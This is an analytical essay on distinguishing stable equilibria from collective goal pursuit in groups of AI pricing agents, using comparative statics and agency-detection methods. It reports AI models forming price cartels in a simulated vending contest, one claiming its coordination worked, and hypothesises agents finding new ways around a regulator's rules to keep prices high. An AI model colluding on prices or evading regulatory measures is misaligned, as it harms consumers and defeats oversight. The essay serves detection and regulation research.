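# Equilibrium or Collective Goal: Testing Groups of AI Systems by Changing the Rules

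## What the test distinguishes

When several AI systems interact, as pricing programs do in an online market, their combined behaviour often settles into a stable pattern. Sometimes the pattern is an equilibrium, a state in which the forces or incentives at work don't lead any part of the system to change. An equilibrium can last for years without any person or program having aimed at it. In other cases, the group pursues the outcome as a goal and works to maintain it. The two can look identical from outside. One way to tell them apart, which goes back to nineteenth-century experiments on frogs, is to change the conditions under which the system operates and see whether the outcome changes or only the means of reaching it.

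In an invented example, two towns each have three vending machines, and an AI program in each machine sets the price of bottled water. If the programs competed only once, they would charge $2, the one-shot Nash equilibrium price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. The price in both towns is $3, and economists call any price above the one-shot equilibrium supracompetitive.

The programs in one town, the learners, have each learned from their own sales that the other machines match a price cut by the next morning and also follow a rise back to $3. A cut therefore gains nothing, and no program has a reason to change its price. The programs in the other town, the keepers, choose whatever behaviour will keep the price at $3. For now, matching one another's cuts is enough to do that.

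An observer with a year of price records could not tell which town was which, because both records show $3 on nearly every day. A brief fault would not reveal the difference either. If one machine mistakenly charges $2.50 for a day, the others match it, the faulty machine goes back up, the rest follow, and within the week the price is $3 again in both towns.

Researchers have found programs that resemble the learners. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses firms that set prices by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each price earns. These firms can reach prices above the competitive level and keep them there forever, without communicating, sharing data or being told to collude. They can do this without learning to punish a firm that cuts its price.

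The closest example to the keepers comes from Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company that has AI models run competing simulated vending businesses. In one contest, Futurism reported, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" But a model's statements like this are weak evidence about the group. In a later contest where the models could e-mail one another, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

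Economists have usually looked for threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes the standard view that high prices count as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains them, since otherwise they may just reflect a failure to optimise. Looking for threats cannot separate the learners from the keepers, because both groups respond to a price cut in the same way.

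*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites the argument that consumers suffer from the high prices themselves, whatever algorithm produced them. That seems right about the harm, but a regulator that wants the price to fall also needs to know what will happen when it intervenes, and that differs between the two towns. Suppose the programs can no longer see the prices on the other machines. Among the learners, the other machines no longer match a price cut, so cutting becomes profitable and the price slides towards $2. The keepers look for another way to hold $3. They might e-mail one another or settle a price list in advance.

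### State and rule

The faulty machine and the hidden prices are different kinds of interference. The *state* of a system is its current condition, such as today's prices. Its *rules* are the incentives, permitted actions and other parameters that govern how the state changes. A *state perturbation* is a one-off change to the state that leaves the rules as they were, while a *rule change* lasts, and participants can adapt to it.

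Ecologists make the same distinction by picturing a ball on a hilly surface. Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003) use this picture to explain how a community of species moves from one stable state to another. The ball's position represents the state, and the shape of the ground represents the parameters. After a small push, the ball rolls back to the bottom of its valley, but a large enough push sends it over the ridge into another valley. If the ground changes shape instead, the lowest point may move, and the ball comes to rest there.

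In a more familiar case, drivers crossing a river divide themselves between a bridge and a tunnel until neither route is quicker. A breakdown on the bridge upsets this division for a morning, but the old division returns by the next day. Such a return to the earlier state after a perturbation is a *restoring response*. If the bridge gets a permanent toll, some drivers switch to the tunnel for good, and the division settles at new proportions. This is *relocation*. Economists predict where the system will settle using comparative statics, which compares the equilibrium before and after a parameter changes.

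Suppose a driver who uses the bridge has to be at work by nine. If the city closes the bridge, the driver takes the tunnel, or leaves earlier and goes the long way round, and still arrives by nine. This is a *counter-move*, a new means of reaching the same outcome as before, adopted because a rule change closed the old means. The closure moves the traffic but doesn't change the driver's arrival time, so asking whether something is an equilibrium or a goal makes sense only for a named outcome. For example, the learners may each pursue their own profit persistently even though nothing in their town pursues a price of $3.

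Whether something counts as a rule depends partly on how we choose to model the system. Beisner and colleagues treat a quantity as a variable if it responds quickly to the rest of the system, and as a parameter if it responds slowly or not at all. Fishing pressure is a parameter if people catch fish at the same rate regardless of how many fish there are, and a variable if the catch responds rapidly to the stock. Similarly, a marketplace's commission is a rule for the pricing programs if the marketplace sets it once a year. If the marketplace adjusts it every hour in response to their prices, it is better to treat it as part of the state.

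### James's filings and frogs

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James wanted a criterion for telling mental activity from mechanical activity. He compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both move straight towards their target when nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings stay pressed against it and never move round its edge, whereas Romeo will climb a wall or find another way round to reach Juliet. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely."

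His other comparison is between air bubbles and a frog under water. Bubbles from a tube at the bottom of a pail rise to the surface. If a jar full of water stands upside down over the pail, the bubbles get stuck inside it, although a short descent to the rim would free them. A frog at the bottom also swims straight up when it needs air, but if it meets the glass, it explores until it has gone back down and out under the rim.

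The frog and the bubbles behave alike until they meet an obstacle, as do Romeo and the iron filings. James concluded that changing the conditions produces a different apparent end each time with inorganic materials, whereas with an intelligent agent it "changes the activity displayed, but not the end reached". In terms of state and rule, the card between the magnet and the filings is a rule change that alters where the filings end up, and Romeo's climb over the wall is a counter-move.

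The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes applied the same reasoning to a change inside the animal, as James recounts. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one, though sometimes only the stump moves. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere trigger mechanism would not switch feet, since pulling the trigger for a gun's empty barrel does not fire the other barrel. James took no position on whether their conclusion about the spinal cord was sound. He cited the experiment to show which principle scientists were already relying on.

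All of these are individuals, but a set of pricing programs is a group. The biologists McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, extend James's criterion to collectives of cells and animals. They reason that a larger collective can survey more of its surroundings and so has a better chance of finding another path, even when its members don't know the goal they contribute to. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* gives an example from newts. The small tubes in a newt's kidney normally have walls eight to ten cells around, enclosing a channel of a particular size. When experimenters enlarge the cells, fewer of them form the same tube. When the cells are enormous, a single one wraps around itself and still leaves a proper channel. Several cells normally build the tube by interacting with their neighbours. A single cell can't do this, so it produces the same result by a different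 mechanism, bending its internal skeleton.

### Why a marble in a bowl passes the older tests

Twentieth-century philosophers tried to define goal-directed behaviour without mentioning minds, and settled on two signs of it. *Persistence* is the tendency to stay on course for a goal, or get back on course, despite disturbances. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes. A standard example is the water content of mammals' blood, which stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that depend on how much water the blood contains.

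But a marble in a bowl also shows both signs, as the philosopher Mark Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and returns there after a knock. A pendulum disturbed by gusts of wind behaves the same way. Hardly anyone thinks a marble has a goal, and Bedau uses the name "equilibrium problem" for the search for a condition that would exclude such cases.

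Marbles are simple, but adding complexity to a system need not give it a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed that several independent variables must govern a goal-directed system, but Bedau shows that a pendulum can meet this condition. If it hangs from a rubber band, temperature affects its motion as well as gravity. If it has a steel bob and a magnet underneath, two independent forces restore it to its resting place. Bedau himself suggests that goal-directed behaviour must be of value to something, as finding grubs is to a woodpecker. Whatever its merits in biology, this suggestion is little help in telling the two towns' vending machines apart, because a price of $3 benefits the sellers in both.

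A better way out is to separate two abilities that persistence covers. Duke University's *Teleology*, a page setting out the biologist Daniel McShea's theory of goal-directedness, describes a trip to the post office. The driver pauses for a phone call, later meets a road closed for repairs, takes a detour and arrives. McShea counts the whole trip as persistence, but the phone call only interrupts the journey, while the closure blocks the route and forces the driver to find another. A marble in a bowl recovers very well from interruptions, but it can't take a detour. If someone fixes a barrier across the side of the bowl, the marble rolls down to the barrier and stops, like the filings at the card.

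*The ground of optimization*, an essay on AI alignment, makes nearly the same comparison. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a much wider range of starting points, despite perturbations. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is one example. The essay then adds a barrier in the ball's way and a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. Under gravity alone the ball gets stuck, but a sufficiently capable robot lifts it over the barrier. The essay regards the difference as one of degree. This seems reasonable because a robot might get the ball over a low barrier but not a high one. An experimenter who sees a counter-move should therefore report which method the rule change blocked, and not assume that the group could get around every other restriction.

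### The four predictions

Combining the two kinds of interference with the two kinds of system gives four predictions.

| Interference | Equilibrium | Goal-pursuer |
|---|---|---|
| **State perturbation**, such as one machine charging $2.50 for a day | Restoring response: the price returns to $3 | Restoring response: the price returns to $3 |
| **Rule change**, such as hiding the other machines' prices | Relocation: the price settles at a new level | Counter-move: the group finds another way to hold $3, perhaps before the rule takes effect |

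Only the lower row separates the two systems, and only if two conditions hold. First, the rule change must be one that would move the equilibrium. If it only gave the price labels a new colour, the learners would presumably stay at $3 too, and the unchanged price would not distinguish them from a goal-pursuer. Second, the group must have another way to reach the same outcome. Without one, a goal-pursuer will fail, and its failure may look like relocation.

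In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) observes that when an action fails, humans sometimes try another means and sometimes change their goal or give up. A fall in price after a rule change is therefore weaker evidence that the AI systems had no collective goal than a successful counter-move is that they had one. Okasha also doubts that behaviour can settle what a system's goal is, because the same actions usually fit several goals. He allows that hypothetical behaviour may help, but would rather look for an inner state that represents the goal. A rule change at least lets an observer record some behaviour that would otherwise be hypothetical.

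The word "goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness. James went further and took the pursuit of ends by chosen means as the mark of mentality. Others have been more cautious. Norbert Wiener and his co-authors, who helped to found cybernetics, used "teleological behaviour" to mean only "purpose controlled by feed-back", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996). McMillen and Levin make no claim about what collectives experience. Experience is also absent from a causal definition of an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

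Behaviour that looks planned can come from a simple procedure. Okasha describes the hunting spider *Portia*, which scans the terrain and then goes round an obstacle, losing sight of its prey on the way. Experiments show that it follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision. The keepers might likewise hold their price at $3 through a simple procedure for trying one means after another. They would still be pursuing that price in the behavioural sense, and a regulator that blocked one means would still have to expect them to try the next.

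## Predicting how an equilibrium responds

If a regulator taxes a market and the price rises from 40 to 44, we can learn little from the change until we predict where an equilibrium would have moved. It might also have moved to 44, or to 48, or stayed at 40. Economists make this prediction using comparative statics, which relies on the same quantity that determines how quickly a system recovers from a push.

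### The formula

Take the drivers who choose between a bridge and a tunnel. Let x be the number who use the bridge and θ (theta) the toll. The rate at which x changes depends on both:

dx/dt = f(x, θ)

The left side is the change in x per day, which the function f gives for any combination of traffic and toll. It is positive when more drivers are switching to the bridge than leaving it, and negative when more are leaving. At the equilibrium, x*, the two flows are equal, so f(x*, θ) = 0.

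The prediction depends on two slopes of f. The slope f_x is the change in f when one more driver uses the bridge and the toll stays the same, and f_θ is the change in f when the toll rises by a dollar and the traffic stays the same. Suppose 100 extra cars slow the crossing enough that 20 drivers a day switch away, so f_x = −0.2, and an extra dollar of toll at first makes 60 drivers a day switch away, so f_θ = −60.

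Now an accident in the tunnel pushes 100 extra drivers onto the bridge. When the displacement from equilibrium, u = x − x*, is small, it follows du/dt = f_x·u, so it shrinks in proportion to e^(f_x·t). After five days about 37 of the extra 100 drivers are still on the bridge, and after a month almost none. The displacement shrinks because f_x is negative; if f_x were positive, any small displacement would grow and the equilibrium would be unstable.

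A toll changes the equilibrium itself. The condition f(x*, θ) = 0 has to hold both before and after the toll rises, so the effect of the toll on f and the effect of the changed traffic on f must cancel: f_x·dx* + f_θ·dθ = 0. Rearranging this gives the comparative-statics formula:

dx*/dθ = −f_θ/f_x

For the bridge, the answer is −(−60)/(−0.2) = −300. A one-dollar toll permanently removes 300 drivers, because with 300 fewer cars the bridge is fast enough to attract 60 drivers a day, which offsets the 60 a day that the toll deters.

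Since f_x appears in both results, a system that recovers slowly from a push also tends to move a long way after a rule change. With f_x at −0.1, the extra traffic would take twice as long to clear and the toll would remove 600 drivers. This link holds only if f_θ stays the same. If drivers reconsidered their route twice as often, f_x and f_θ would both double, so the traffic would recover in half the time but the toll would still remove 300 drivers.

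The economist Paul Samuelson named this link between recovery and relocation the *correspondence principle* in the 1940s. He wrote that "One interested only in fruitful statics must study dynamics" (quoted in Backhouse, 2015, *Revisiting Samuelson's Foundations of Economic Analysis*). If an equilibrium is stable, f_x is negative, so dx*/dθ has the same sign as f_θ. An observer who knows that the system recovers from small pushes and which way the new rule first pushes it can therefore predict which way it will finally move.

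Backhouse also explains why Samuelson needed the principle. Samuelson could derive predictions about a single firm or consumer by assuming that it maximises something, but a group as a whole doesn't maximise anything. For groups, he instead assumed that equilibria are stable, because unstable ones don't last and so observers will seldom see them. He added that this assumption has "no teleological or normative significance", meaning that a stable price need not be anyone's aim.

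The principle has limits. *Correspondence Principle* (Echenique, 2008) describes it as a relation that exists "in certain economic models". Stability determines the sign of the response when there is a single variable, but with many variables f_x becomes a table of slopes, and stability alone doesn't determine which way each variable moves.

### A market with two firms

Suppose two firms make the same product, each at a cost of 10 per unit. Each firm decides how much to make, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Economists call this a Cournot market, and its arithmetic is simpler than for the vending machines, which set prices directly.

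If the firms make q₁ and q₂, the first firm earns (100 − q₁ − q₂ − 10) × q₁. Its profit is highest when q₁ = (90 − q₂)/2, which is its *best response* to the other firm's output. The second firm's best response has the same form. Both equations hold only when each firm makes 30, which gives a price of 40 and a profit of 900 each. This is the Nash equilibrium for independent firms. Firms acting jointly would start from a higher price.

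The table shows two experiments on this market. In the first, an experimenter forces one firm to cut its output to 20 for a single round. In the second, a regulator imposes a lasting tax of 12 per unit, which raises each firm's unit cost to 22 and changes its best response to (78 − the other's output)/2. In every later round, each firm chooses its best response to the other's output in the previous round.

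| Round | Outputs after the forced cut | Price | Outputs after the tax | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30, 30 | 40 | 30, 30 | 40 |
| 1 | 20, 30 | 50 | 24, 24 | 52 |
| 2 | 30, 35 | 35 | 27, 27 | 46 |
| 3 | 27.5, 30 | 42.5 | 25.5, 25.5 | 49 |
| 4 | 30, 31.25 | 38.75 | 26.25, 26.25 | 47.5 |
| Eventually | 30, 30 | 40 | 26, 26 | 48 |

Both prices swing above and below their final values, and the distance from those values halves each round. After the forced cut, the price approaches 40, its old level, while under the tax it approaches 48. The early rounds are a poor guide to which is happening, since the prices after one round are 50 and 52.

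The formula gives the same answer for the tax. Suppose each firm makes x and moves gradually towards its best response, so that f(x, θ) = (90 − θ − x)/2 − x, where θ is the tax. Then f_x = −1.5 and f_θ = −0.5, so dx*/dθ = −1/3. A tax of 12 therefore lowers each firm's output by 4 and raises the price by 8. The formula is exact here, even for a large tax, because every relationship is linear. In most systems it is an approximation that gets worse as the rule change gets larger.

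A market can also have an equilibrium that it never reaches. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, study the same kind of market with any number of firms. They cite an older finding that when all firms revise their outputs at once, a market with two firms converges, one with three oscillates forever, and one with more is unstable. With three firms and the costs above, the equilibrium output is 22.5 each. But if all three start at 20, their outputs alternate between 20 and 25, and the price alternates between 40 and 25. Liu and colleagues prove that if outputs can't go below zero, such a market always ends up either at a Nash equilibrium or in a two-round cycle.

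The oscillation comes from the firms' timing. If they revise one after another, they reach the equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues note. They also reach it if each moves only a small part of the way towards its best response each round. So an observer should check that the system settles before using the formula.

### Several equilibria and tipping points

The formula describes what happens close to one equilibrium. Suppose that instead of taxing each unit, the regulator charges a flat fee per round to every firm that produces anything, and the firms revise their outputs in turn. The fee doesn't depend on how much a firm produces, so a firm that stays open has the same best response as before. Then f_θ is zero, and so is the predicted change.

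That prediction is correct up to a fee of 900, which is what each firm earns before paying it. At 901, the firm whose turn comes first shuts down, the other raises its output to 45, and the price jumps from 40 to 55. The market has a *flat region*, where even a large rule change has no effect, next to a *tipping point*, where a tiny change has a large effect. If the price stayed at 40 under a fee of 800, that would therefore not be evidence that a group was defending it.

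At a fee of 800 the market also has more than one equilibrium. In one, both firms make 30 and keep 100 each after the fee. In another, one firm makes 45 and the other stays closed, because the most the closed firm could earn is 506.25, by making 22.5, and that would not cover the fee. The price may be 40 or 55 under the same rules, depending on what happened earlier.

Suppose the fee rises to 901, one firm closes, and the regulator then lowers the fee to 800. The price stays at 55 and returns to 40 only if the fee falls below 506.25. This is *hysteresis*, the persistence of an outcome after its cause has gone. Someone who knew only that the fee had risen and fallen might think the industry was trying to keep the price high.

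The fee also makes the effect of a one-off push harder to predict. Suppose an experimenter forces one firm's output down to 20 and the other responds with 35. The first firm's best response is then 27.5, which earns 756.25 before the fee. With a fee of 700 it keeps producing, and the price returns to 40. With a fee of 800 it closes, and the price goes to 55 and stays there. The push has moved the firms to a different equilibrium, and the higher the fee, the smaller the push needed to do this. If the firms revised their outputs at the same time instead of in turn, the same push at a fee of 800 would leave the price alternating between 70 and 25.

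Economists have found similar behaviour in Cournot markets. *Cournot Duopoly with Kinked Demand according to Palander and Wald* describes work that Tord Palander presented in 1936 on two firms facing a kinked demand curve. The kink can give a firm two locally optimal outputs, so its best response jumps from one to the other. Palander found several coexisting stable equilibria, but from some starting points the market went into a two-round cycle instead. Agiza et al. (1999) analyse a Cournot game with up to eight Nash equilibria, up to four of which can be stable at once.

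The prediction may therefore have to be a list of outcomes. An observer should work out all the stable equilibria under the new rules and check whether the old outcome is among them. If it is, the system may stay there even if it has no collective goal. A jump to a distant outcome is also consistent with the equilibrium explanation if the rule change has taken the system past a tipping point.

In a smooth system, there may be some warning before a tipping point. As the system approaches it, f_x rises towards zero, so the system recovers more slowly from small pushes and the formula predicts a larger response. In the ecologists' picture, the valley flattens. There is no such warning in the market with the fee, because closing down is an abrupt decision. While both firms stay open, they recover from a small push at the same rate whether the fee is 0 or 890.

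At an unstable equilibrium the formula can give the wrong direction. Bhagwati, Brecher and Hatta, in *The Global Correspondence Principle*, show this for a market in which the price rises when buyers want more than sellers offer, and falls when they want less. Suppose a rule change creates a surplus of goods. If f_x is positive, the formula gives a higher price, because the old equilibrium has moved up. But the surplus drives the price down, away from that equilibrium, until the price reaches another one, which may be far away.

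Bhagwati and colleagues suggest keeping the old price, applying the new rule, and seeing which way the system starts to move. They prove that the price will end up somewhere in that direction, however large the rule change and whether or not the old equilibrium was stable. In the two-firm market, f(30, 12) is −6, so output must fall. Their proof covers a market with a single relative price and gives only the direction of the price change.

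### Predicting direction without smoothness

An observer of real pricing programs will rarely know f well enough to calculate its slopes, and f may not have slopes. For example, if a firm can ship only in loads of 10 units, its output moves in steps. When the other firm makes 30, the first firm's best choice is 30 for any tax below 10 and 20 for a tax slightly above it, a jump the formula can't predict.

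The direction is still easy to predict. A tax of 12 per unit adds 120 to the extra cost of producing 30 units instead of 20. If 30 units weren't more profitable than 20 without the tax, they can't be with it. So as long as the other firm's output stays the same, a tax can reduce the firm's output or leave it unchanged, but can't increase it. This reasoning uses no derivatives, so it works for smooth curves, steps and kinks.

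The argument about the tax is a simple case of *monotone comparative statics*, a set of methods for predicting whether a choice goes up or down when a parameter changes. Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for the best choices to move in one direction with the parameter. One part of the condition, the *single-crossing property*, generalises the argument about the tax. It requires that if a higher choice beats a lower one at some value of the parameter, it still beats the lower one at any higher value. The other part applies when someone chooses several things at once, and roughly requires that raising one doesn't make raising the others less attractive.

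This matters because a rule change has indirect effects as well as direct ones. In the two-firm market, a tax of 12 would make each firm cut its output by 6 if the other stayed at 30. But each firm's cut leaves room for the other to sell more, so each firm's output recovers by 2 and the net cut is 4. The direct effect is larger here, but the single-crossing property alone doesn't guarantee that. The direction of the response is easier to predict when the indirect effects reinforce the direct one, as when sellers of similar products each raise their price if the others do.

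The correspondence principle applies to games of that kind without any calculus. *Comparative Statics by Adaptative Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle* shows that raising the parameter sets off a learning process that leads to higher values of the outcome, so a theory that predicts a lower value must rely on an unstable equilibrium. If an observer knows that the programs in a group follow one another's price rises, and that a new rule gives each of them a reason to charge more, the observer can predict that the price will rise, but not by how much.

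The test usually compares just two regimes, and *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) shows that the required conditions are weaker in that case. Both regimes can violate the condition on joint choices, provided that a third problem between them satisfies it. One example is a polluting monopolist that chooses its output and its spending on research. To compare a tax on emissions with a subsidy for research, the paper uses the case with neither policy as the problem in between. If output and research reinforce each other there, both are at least as high under the subsidy as under the tax.

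### Slow adjustment

Even a correct prediction looks wrong if the observer checks it too early. Suppose the two firms move only a tenth of the way to their best response in each round. Once the tax of 12 is imposed, the price is 41.20 after one round, 44.45 after five and 47.69 after twenty. An observer who expected 48 and checked after the first round might think the firms were resisting the tax.

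Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2025), in *Comparative Statics with Adjustment Costs and the Le Chatelier Principle*, show how general this pattern is. They study a decision-maker who faces adjustment costs. If not adjusting costs least, these costs don't reverse the direction of the response. If a smaller adjustment also never costs more than a larger one, the short-run response is no larger than the long-run one. This is the Le Chatelier principle, which Samuelson introduced into economics. For instance, a monopolist whose costs rise will raise its price at first and then raise it further.

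Their theorems don't carry over automatically to a group whose members react to one another. In the table, the price jumps to 52 in the first round after the tax, above its final level of 48. A group's short-run response can therefore be larger than its final response as well as smaller.

A small one-off push helps to show how long to wait for the price to adjust after a tax. If the firms move a tenth of the way each round, the gap between the price and its equilibrium shrinks by 15 per cent per round, whether a forced cut or a tax opened it. An observer can therefore measure that rate after the push and use it to calculate how far the price should have moved at any time after the tax. If the price then stalled at 44 for fifty rounds, slow adjustment of this kind couldn't explain the stall.

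A fixed cost of changing output could keep the price where it is even if nobody is trying to hold it there. Suppose it costs a firm 40 to change its output by any amount, and the firm looks only one round ahead. After the tax, with the other firm at 30, staying at 30 earns 540 and cutting output to 24 earns 576. The gain of 36 doesn't cover the cost, so neither firm changes its output and the price stays at 40. A firm that looked further ahead would cut its output, because it would gain the 36 again in later rounds. Dekel and colleagues likewise find that, under somewhat stronger assumptions, short-sighted decision-makers adjust more sluggishly than far-sighted ones. A larger tax would also make short-sighted firms respond. At 20 per unit, the first firm to cut its output would gain 100, well above the cost of changing.

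## Predicting how a goal-pursuer responds

If a group pursues a goal, it should respond to a change of rules by changing what it does so that it still reaches that goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy here is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, such as "match the lowest price on the street".

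A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets the definition, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't meet it, because the rock wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, even though it stops the water as well as any agent could.

### A mouse on ice

The main example in the paper is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1.

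If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, its chance is 0.30. An experimenter can change the ice, the location of the cheese, or both.

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Best choice | Chance of getting the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | Right | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | Left | 0.70 |
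| 0.25 | 0.9 | Left | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | Right | 0.70 |

A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the changes switches direction when the experimenter makes only one of them. In the third row it sets off to the left because it expects to slide to the right. A clockwork mouse that always went right would do as well as this mouse in the first and last rows, but in the middle two its chance of getting the cheese would fall to 0.30.

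The chance of success stays at exactly 0.70 only because the changes are mirror images. If the ice became a little more slippery, so that the mouse ended up on its chosen side with probability 0.6, going right would still be best, but the chance of getting the cheese would fall to 0.58 even though the mouse wanted it as much as before.

### One round or every round

Kenton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of variable. *Object-level variables* describe what happens in a particular round: which way the mouse goes, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. *Mechanism variables* determine how those events depend on one another. They include the slipperiness of the ice, the probabilities for the cheese and the mouse's decision rule.

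The paper illustrates the difference with an experimenter who puts the mouse through the same situation many times, with the mouse learning only from earlier rounds. An object-level intervention affects a single round after the mouse has finished learning, so the mouse can't adapt its policy to it. For example, the experimenter might pick the mouse up once and put it down on the left. A mechanism intervention, such as moving the cheese permanently, affects every round, so the mouse can learn about it and change its decision rule.

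An object-level intervention is therefore a state perturbation, and a mechanism intervention is a rule change. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues make the same distinction in *Agency from a causal perspective*, based on whether the agent can adapt its policy to the intervention. So a one-day fault in a vending machine can't distinguish the learners from the keepers, because neither group has to change its policy to deal with it.

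A rule change is therefore a fair test only if the group can find out about it. Drivers who first learn of a bridge toll from a bill at the end of the year have no reason to change their route before then, whatever their goals.

The line is less clear for systems that can think about their own policies. In a comment on *Discovering Agents*, a post about the paper on the online forum LessWrong, Roman Leventov objected to the assumption that policies change only between rounds. He pointed out that an agent capable of reflection can switch its policy in response to a single event. A language model that runs a vending machine might take another machine's one-day price cut as the start of a price war and rewrite its whole strategy. An experimenter who uses small pushes to measure how fast a group recovers should therefore check that the group behaves after the last push much as it did before the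 first.

### Separating ends from means

The mouse adapts to changes in the ice and in the location of the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because the ice affects where it ends up. Kenton and colleagues identify which variables an agent values for their own sake by cutting the connection between a variable and its effects.

Suppose the experimenter starts handing out the cheese by coin toss, wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that chose its square only as a means to get cheese no longer has any reason to prefer one square to the other, so it stops adapting to changes in the ice. If the mouse instead liked the right-hand square for its warmth, it would keep adapting to the ice even after the coin toss was introduced.

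Another check is to stop the mouse's choice of direction from influencing where it ends up. A mouse that chose its direction in order to get cheese then stops responding when the cheese moves. If it still turned towards the cheese, the cause might be a reflex triggered by the smell. Kenton and colleagues count a response as goal-directed only if it disappears when the behaviour has no effects.

The same method could show whether the keepers value a price of $3 for itself or for the profit it brings. Suppose the marketplace kept the takings and paid each machine's owner a fixed daily sum, so that the price no longer affected the owners' profit. If the marketplace then hid the other machines' prices from each keeper, the keepers would look for another way to coordinate if they wanted the price itself, but would have no reason to if they had held $3 for profit.

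The goal a test identifies depends on which variables the tester includes. The paper gives the example of a designer whose blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, which determines whether its readings are correct. If the analysis includes all three variables, it identifies correct readings as the designer's goal. If it leaves out the readings, the thermometer itself appears to be the goal. A regulator who recorded prices but not profits could make the same mistake and conclude that a profit-seeking group wanted a high price for its own sake.

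Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies the agents and their goals, but only under strong assumptions. For example, every agent must do as well as it can under every set of rules, and the experimenter must be able to change every mechanism at will. No regulator has that much control over a market. A co-author wrote in the LessWrong discussion that the experiment is useful mainly because someone could run it in principle, which helps people think clearly about agency even when they can't run it.

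The number of agents the method finds can also depend on how finely the tester describes the system. One of the paper's examples is an *actor-critic* program, in which one part, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The method finds two agents in a detailed description of the program, an actor that tries to follow the critic's advice and a critic that tries to make accurate predictions. It finds only one agent in a coarser description, with an incentive to influence the reward. The method also wrongly merges a human and a robot into a single agent if they share the same goal, an error that matters for groups.

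### Thermostats, frozen programs and the people who build them

A thermostat copes well with an open window, but not with a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. When the room is too cold, the thermostat still switches the heater on, and the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent because it doesn't adapt to the change. However, designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

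The same reasoning applies to many AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Developers often freeze the policy after training. If its actions later have different effects, the frozen policy carries on as before, but retraining it in the new conditions would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

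A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the authors replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which can adapt without being rebuilt or re-evolved.

These forms of adaptation differ greatly in speed. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. Suppose a supplier provides frozen pricing programs for a town's vending machines and retrains them every three months. A new rule in January lowers the price from $3 to $2.20, and the price returns to $3 after the April retraining. If the system consists of the programs alone, the January programs failed to keep the price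 at $3 and different programs replaced them. If the system includes the supplier, the return to $3 may be a counter-move that took three months.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this one. An observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A frozen policy is adaptive in that its output varies with its input, but fixed in that the same input always produces the same output. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but they are less so for a regulator, because it knows how long its rule will last and which companies it has power over. The test of a rule meant to last for years should include retraining. The tester should settle the boundary and the length of the test before the rule changes, because it would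 otherwise be easy to choose whichever boundary gave the preferred answer.

A language model can adapt even when its parameters are frozen. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) compares several systems by how they adapt. A thermostat doesn't adapt. Some robotic grippers update their policy's parameters, for example when a finger becomes less responsive. A language model can adjust to what it reads in a conversation while its parameters stay the same. A frozen model that runs a vending machine could therefore read the announcement of a new rule and change its behaviour within the hour. To test such a model as a fixed system, the experimenter would also have to control what it reads and remembers.

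Miehling and colleagues add that this kind of agency is about choosing means and doesn't require a system to choose its own ends. If the owners had told the keepers to hold the price at $3, the keepers would still be pursuing that price.

### Maximisers move too

A group that maximises something will usually change its behaviour when the rules change, and comparative statics predicts that change just as it does for independent firms. The test therefore can't tell a goal-pursuer from an equilibrium just by checking whether behaviour changes.

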